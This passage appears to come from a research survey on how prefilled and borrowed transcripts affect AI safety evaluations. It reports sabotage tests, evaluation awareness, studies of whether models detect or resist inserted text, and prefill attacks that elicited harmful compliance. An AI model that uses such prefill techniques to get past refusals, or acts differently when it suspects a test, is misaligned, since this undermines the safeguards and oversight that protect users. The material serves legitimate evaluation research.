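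Some tests of real models have found no confirmed sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave four models from Anthropic and OpenAI opportunities to sabotage safety research and let them act freely. A grader model flagged some of the runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and found that all were false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that external testers found no instance of the model compromising safety research in unprompted tests. These results are good evidence that the models don't often start sabotage in these scenarios, but they don't show what the models would do if they had already started.

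That second question can matter for safety in its own right. Wang and colleagues argue that a well-behaved model should always stop when it is in the middle of serious misconduct, however it got there. A model that occasionally drifts into bad behaviour would then correct itself before going further. So if a model continues the misconduct in a borrowed transcript, it lacks a safeguard it should have, at least in that kind of context. Stopping is weaker evidence that the model has the safeguard, since it may have stopped only because it noticed the prefill.

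The entry rate also loses its importance when someone else can supply the entry, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on the continuation rate. After late changes to its training, Claude Opus 4 very rarely complied with requests such as buying drugs or planning attacks. According to Anthropic, when it did comply, there was generally both a harmful system prompt and an extensive prefill, which usually had to be repeated at every turn and often contained expert knowledge.

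Anthropic no longer generally lets outside users prefill an unfinished turn in Claude Opus 4.6 and newer models. It considers such prefilling more powerful than inserting complete earlier turns. For Claude Mythos Preview, it also measured "full-turn prefill susceptibility", a score for concerning behaviour after another model has inserted complete harmful turns in Claude's voice.

### Collecting fresh trajectories from each model

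The opposite choice is to have each model produce its own transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which measures how well models can distinguish tests from real use, does this for its test transcripts. An earlier benchmark used a fixed collection of transcripts, whereas *EvalDetectBench* runs each model through the tests afresh so that the transcripts reflect that model's own behaviour and not "a frozen log from a different model". Li and colleagues could not do the same for real use, so they took those transcripts from collections of conversations with various models.

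They then measured how much the scores depended on which model had written the transcript. Six models each judged about 50 transcripts of real use from each of the six. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Every judge rated the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Models gave similar scores to transcripts from their own family and from other families, so the effect doesn't seem to come from models recognising their own writing. A further analysis traced it mainly to the writer's style, and less to the tasks users had set.

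One compromise is to keep a borrowed transcript but let the model being tested rewrite the end. Li and colleagues tried this by removing up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and having the judge model regenerate them. The original writer still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variance in the scores, with no steady decline as the judge rewrote more. These scores are judgements about transcripts, so they don't directly measure what a model would do next. They do suggest that a borrowed beginning can keep influencing a measurement well after the model has started writing its own messages.

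When each model generates a fresh trajectory, researchers can no longer compare models on identical text, and few runs will reach a rare state. A researcher can partly address this by collecting the runs in which a model does enter the state, then resampling from just before the critical step. This way, the model continues its own text, and the researcher can also use the first stage to estimate how often it enters the state. But if it does so in 1 in 10,000 runs, finding 100 such starting points would take about a million runs.

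Using text from a closely related model takes fewer resources, but it can hide new problems in the model being tested. In its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had an investigator model explore about 1,150 scenarios, some of which continued real sessions where Claude Opus 4.6 or an earlier version of Mythos Preview had acted recklessly. A model that behaved just as badly in different situations would look safer than it is. Anthropic expected any such bias to be small and to slightly favour Claude Sonnet 4.6, because none of the sessions came from that model. Anthropic is looking for ways to cover more situations without relying on continuations.

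## Tests of whether models notice that text was prefilled

Prefilled text can also mislead a researcher if the model notices that it did not write the text. The model may then treat the text as someone else's, suspect that it is being tested, or return to its usual behaviour only because it noticed. Wang and colleagues measured how well models distinguish inserted text from their own, an ability they call prefill awareness, by testing for detection and resistance. Detection means that the model, when asked, correctly reports that some of its earlier text came from elsewhere. Resistance means that its continuation moves from the position in the prefill back towards its usual one, whether or not it mentions the prefill.

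### A test with everyday preferences

A model may reject a harmful prefill because it is harmful, without recognising that someone inserted it. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked each model about trivial choices, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote the 1,527 questions and seven rewordings of each. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. Eight models that accept prefills had enough stable preferences to be included, with 346 to 673 questions each.

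Each model wrote its own prefills, following an instruction to argue either for the option it normally chose or for the other one. The researchers then removed the instruction and placed the text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its visible answer, or in a complete earlier reply, followed by a user message asking for a final choice. This text is off-policy but keeps much of the model's style, so it is harder to recognise as prefilled than another model's writing is.

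After the model continued the text, the researchers used GPT-5 to judge which option the model finally chose. They then told the model that its earlier text might contain a prefill attack and asked it to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning.

When the prefilled reasoning argued for the option Claude Opus 4.5 normally rejected, Opus detected prefills with a balanced accuracy of 67.6% and resisted 48.6% of them. It never called its own answers prefilled, so this implies that it noticed about 35% of the prefills. It did about as well when the start of its visible answer was prefilled, but noticed only 9% of the invented earlier replies.

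Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed far more prefills, including 89% of those in its reasoning, and wrongly disowned at most 4% of its own answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 noticed almost none. Each model answered its own set of questions, so these rates are not strictly comparable.

The rates also depend on how the researchers ask. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it noted in its reasoning 95% of the prefills. When the question asked only whether Opus had written every word, without mentioning prefill attacks, its accuracy fell for all three kinds of prefill. A model that seems unaware under one wording may do much better under another.

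In another test, the researchers used the system prompt to warn Opus about prefills. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. The warning also told Opus not to let such text steer it, so the increase in resistance may partly come from following that instruction rather than from noticing the prefill.

### Noticing a prefill and resisting it

Opus 4.5 often did one without the other:

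| Location of the prefill | Noticed it but followed it | Resisted it but did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the visible answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Across all models, kinds of prefill and directions of argument, the correlation between balanced accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. This correlation is between average rates, so noticing and resisting could still be related within a single conversation. The rates for prefilled reasoning imply that Opus both noticed and resisted in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% (0.35 × 0.486) expected if the two were independent.

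Some of this overlap may come from the order of the test. Opus answers the question about prefills after writing its continuation, so if the continuation reverses what came before, the contradiction is already in the text when Opus answers. About half of Opus's explanations for disowning an earlier reply cited such a contradiction.

A researcher can't remove the effects of a prefill by discarding the cases in which the model answers "not me", because the model resists many other prefills without reporting them. In about 40% of the continuations that resisted, Opus gave its usual answer without commenting on the change. More often it used a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" before reversing, as a person might after reconsidering.

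### Effects of style and preference

To find out what drives detection and resistance, Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the prefills in their own style while keeping the arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If a model started with a detection rate of 35%, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise the rate to about 72%. Gemini 3 Flash, the only other model that noticed prefills more often than chance, showed no such effect. Rewording had little consistent effect on resistance in any model.

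Preference, by contrast, affected resistance more than detection. When a prefill argued against the model's usual choice, the odds of resistance rose by a factor of 6.5 to 32, depending on the model. The odds of detection rose by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7 in the four models that noticed prefills. Opus 4.5 also resisted more on questions where its preference was more stable, but its detection rate stayed about the same.

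Having another model paraphrase the text, as in the study of Gemma's frustration, is a risky way to remove the writer's style because it replaces one foreign style with another. Paraphrasing made Claude models more likely to detect the prefill. It probably mattered less for the models in that study, since rewording had little effect on detection in Gemma 3 27B and the other open models that Wang and colleagues tested.

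Showing the model five of its own ordinary answers before it wrote the prefills worked better. Opus 4.5 then noticed only 6% of the prefills placed in its reasoning and none of those placed elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection of prefilled reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less, as one would expect if it depends mainly on the stance the prefill takes.

Low detection can also mean that the foreign style was not distinctive enough. Gemma 3 27B noticed 1% of prefills in capital letters and 33% of those in pirate language, but 96% of those in a cute internet slang full of stutters and misspellings. Such extreme styles may lead a model to role-play, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary prefills. But they show that Gemma can deny having written text in its own turn.

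Opus 4.5's explanations suggest that it also used the placement of the reasoning as a cue. Where a company does not allow prefills in a model's hidden reasoning, the researchers put the text in the visible answer, after a tag that marks it as reasoning. In 97% of its explanations for disowning this text, Opus cited an unusual structure, mainly the tag. However, Opus disowned none of the untouched answers when it had to answer at once. If those answers also contained the tag, as the published examples do, the tag can't be the whole cause. Still, the result may not apply to a prefill in a model's real reasoning.

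A model can resist prefilled text at a very high rate without recognising it as prefilled. The researchers repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. On prefilled reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, close to chance. Its continuations criticised the question or treated the prefill as the model's own mistake, for example by attributing it to "overthinking", and almost none denied that the text was the model's own.

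This is relevant to the earlier finding that newer models seldom continue misconduct begun by another model. They could be rejecting the misconduct without noticing that another model wrote it. However, those transcripts are much longer than a few sentences about a preference and give a model many more clues about who wrote them.

### Coding tasks, chats and misconduct

When Wang and colleagues asked models about the misconduct transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of them. This would be strong evidence of recognition if Opus acknowledged writing most transcripts of its own misconduct, but the researchers had none. A model that also denied writing 88% of its own text would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Some models do have a bias towards denying authorship. In one analysis of coding transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all of them, including most of its own successful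 work.

For harmless tasks, the researchers could collect each model's own transcripts. Six models fixed software bugs, carried out simulated office tasks and chatted with a simulated user, and then judged their own transcripts and each other's. Claude models did not have to distinguish their own work from that of other Claude models. The results for two of the six show how much depended on the task and the question:

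| Question put to the model | Opus 4.5, coding | Opus 4.5, chats | GPT-5.2, coding | GPT-5.2, chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question about inserted text | 80% | 52% | 41% | 74% |
| No mention of insertion | 54% | 55% | 42% | 54% |
| Names prefill attacks and asks for reasoning | 52% | 51% | 55% | 66% |
| Describes prefill attacks and their signs | 77% | 52% | 58% | 73% |

These are balanced accuracies, so chance is 50%. Opus recognised its own coding transcripts but not its own chats, and GPT-5.2 did the reverse. Reasoning had helped Opus greatly with prefilled preferences, but it removed nearly all of Opus's advantage on coding.

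Even a score of 80% does not necessarily mean that a model recognized the writer. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if it ended in success. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Suppose a model solves 80% of its tasks and other models solve 40% of theirs. If it claims every success and denies writing every failure, it will be right about 80% of its own transcripts and 60% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 70% without any information about who wrote them.

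Hidden formatting can also affect whether a model attributes text to itself. The evaluation software had added tags only to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it was not the author. Removing them changed its attributions on chats by 24 percentage points.

To compare models without these differences, the researchers took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one assistant message in each with text from another source, usually another model. Fourteen models rated how likely the message was to have come from a different source than the other assistant messages. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, so it usually rated the original messages as more likely to have come from a different source than the replacements.

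All the models judged the same conversations, so differences in task success can't explain the ranking. The original messages also didn't come from the models under test. The task was to find the message that didn't fit the rest of the conversation, which a model could do well without recognising its own writing.

Models rarely mention an inserted message unless someone asks. When the researchers only asked them to continue these conversations, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. Opus 4.5 did so after an inserted reply in which the assistant boasted about committing fraud, saying that the earlier messages were "not things I would actually say".

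Inserted text can affect a model's output even when the model doesn't mention it. The researchers inserted a formal reply with a list of resources into a casual conversation about local crime. When asked about the message, Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance that it hadn't written it at 85%. When it continued the conversation without being asked, it didn't mention the message but adopted the message's formal, structured style.

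### Self-reports after harmful prefills

Models can also claim to have meant harmful text that they would normally refuse to write. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They prefilled the start of an answer to each of 1,085 harmful requests and let the model finish it. They then asked the model, as Lindsey had, whether it had meant its answer or given it by accident. A classifier sorted the replies by whether the model claimed the answer or rejected it.

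Where the prefill had changed whether the answer was safe, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the prefilled answers as intended. This rate needs a baseline, because some models reject almost anything. Across all the requests, Qwen3-4B claimed only 11% of its prefilled answers, but it also claimed only 16% of the answers it had written freely. Qwen3-32B claimed 86% of both. The researchers therefore used the difference:

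recognition gap = P(claims the answer | wrote it freely) − P(claims the answer | prefilled)

When the prefill had changed whether the answer was safe, Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74 percentage points, but its output still claimed 12.7% of the prefilled answers as its own. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

A positive gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised the prefill. In most of these cases the model had refused when it wrote freely and complied after the prefill, so it could produce a gap just by standing by refusals and apologising for harmful answers. With harmless prefills of the same length, the Qwen models' gaps shrank to within one point of zero, so they had been responding to harm. The two larger Gemma models' gaps were at least as large as with harmful prefills. But the harmless text was unrelated to the user's request, and Gemma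 may have rejected it for being off topic.

The reasons in the models' responses also concern harm more than authorship. Llama's responses usually cited a violation of its policies, Gemma's cited a failure of its safety protocols, and Qwen's mostly described the answer as unintended. The researchers sorted 6,767 rejections by reason into eight categories, none of which was that someone else had written the text. Only 0.4% of the rejections fell outside these categories. However, the question offered only intention or accident as explanations, so the models were not prompted to consider another author.

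Asking "Did anyone tamper with your response?" gave different results. The three larger Qwen models almost always denied tampering, whether or not their response had been prefilled, so their gaps fell to zero. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B still had gaps of 24 and 27 points. Researchers therefore can't use a model's answer to one of these questions in place of its answer to the other.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the source of the signal in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They took a direction in activation space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is closely tied to refusal, edited each model's weights so that it could no longer write along this direction, and reran the evaluation. The recognition gap fell to within six points of zero in all six models.

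Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-14B it narrowed the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The difference between the two was clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where removing a random direction left a gap of about 18 points and removing the refusal direction left a gap of 2 points.

Refusal thus seems to account for most of the signal, but removing the refusal direction could also narrow the gap in another way. A model without that direction tends to comply with harmful requests even without a prefill, so its free answers become more like its prefilled ones, leaving less difference for it to report. One could test whether the self-report itself depends on the refusal direction by keeping the original conversations and removing the direction only while the model processes the follow-up question.

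The researchers also used three methods to train models to answer the question correctly. On a held-out benchmark, all three widened the gap in every trained model with 8 billion or more parameters. But the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the gap on that question fell from 13 points to 5 or less. Most of the trained models also became more likely to comply with harmful prefills, by up to 29 points.

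### Related measurements on newer models

Reports from autumn 2026 measure related abilities in newer models. Anthropic used interpretability tools to audit Claude Mythos 5.2 and found strong evidence in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses these results and criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A prefill can make a model suspect a test, but so can an artificial scenario with no prefill.

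Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Susceptibility is close to the opposite of resistance, so it doesn't show whether the model noticed the text. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track prefill awareness itself. Anthropic restricts prefilling by outside users, so it is best placed to repeat the tests of reasoning and visible answers on its newer models.

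### Controls for recognition

The most useful control is a baseline of the model's own text. Researchers can collect transcripts that the model wrote in the same setting, ask it the same question about them, and report how often it answers that it did not write them. Transcripts of the model's own serious misconduct are scarce, so harmless ones can serve as a partial substitute. Suppose a model gives this answer for 10% of its own harmless transcripts, 35% of another model's harmless transcripts, and 88% of another model's transcripts that contain misconduct. The change of writer then accounts for 25 points on harmless text. The other 53 points appear only when the text contains misconduct, and the model might deny writing its own misconduct just as often.

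Harmless prefills need to answer the user's request, or a model may reject them because they are irrelevant, as Gemma may have done. They also need to match the harmful prefills in length and position. If a model then reacts to a harmful prefill and not to its harmless match, it is probably reacting to the harm.

To match the model's style, researchers can have the model under test write the prefill itself, using several of its ordinary answers as examples. They should check the result with more than one wording of the detection question, and ask it in a separate copy of the conversation so that it can't influence the continuation they want to measure. Asking another model to imitate the style is less reliable. In the test with replaced messages, several models found imitations and paraphrases slightly more suspicious than other inserted text. Even a perfect style match will not remove resistance,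 which depends mostly on whether the model agrees with the prefill.

Researchers also need to check the raw requests for hidden formatting. Passing the model's own transcripts and the borrowed ones through the same software gives both the same artefacts. It helps to balance the two sets for length and task success, so that a model can't identify its own work from the fact that its tests passed.

The same baselines help interpret activations. In the earlier example, a distress probe scored 2 on a model's own calm answer and 5 on a borrowed upset one. If it also scored 3 on a borrowed calm answer, borrowing would account for about 1 point of the 3-point difference, assuming it affects calm and upset text equally.
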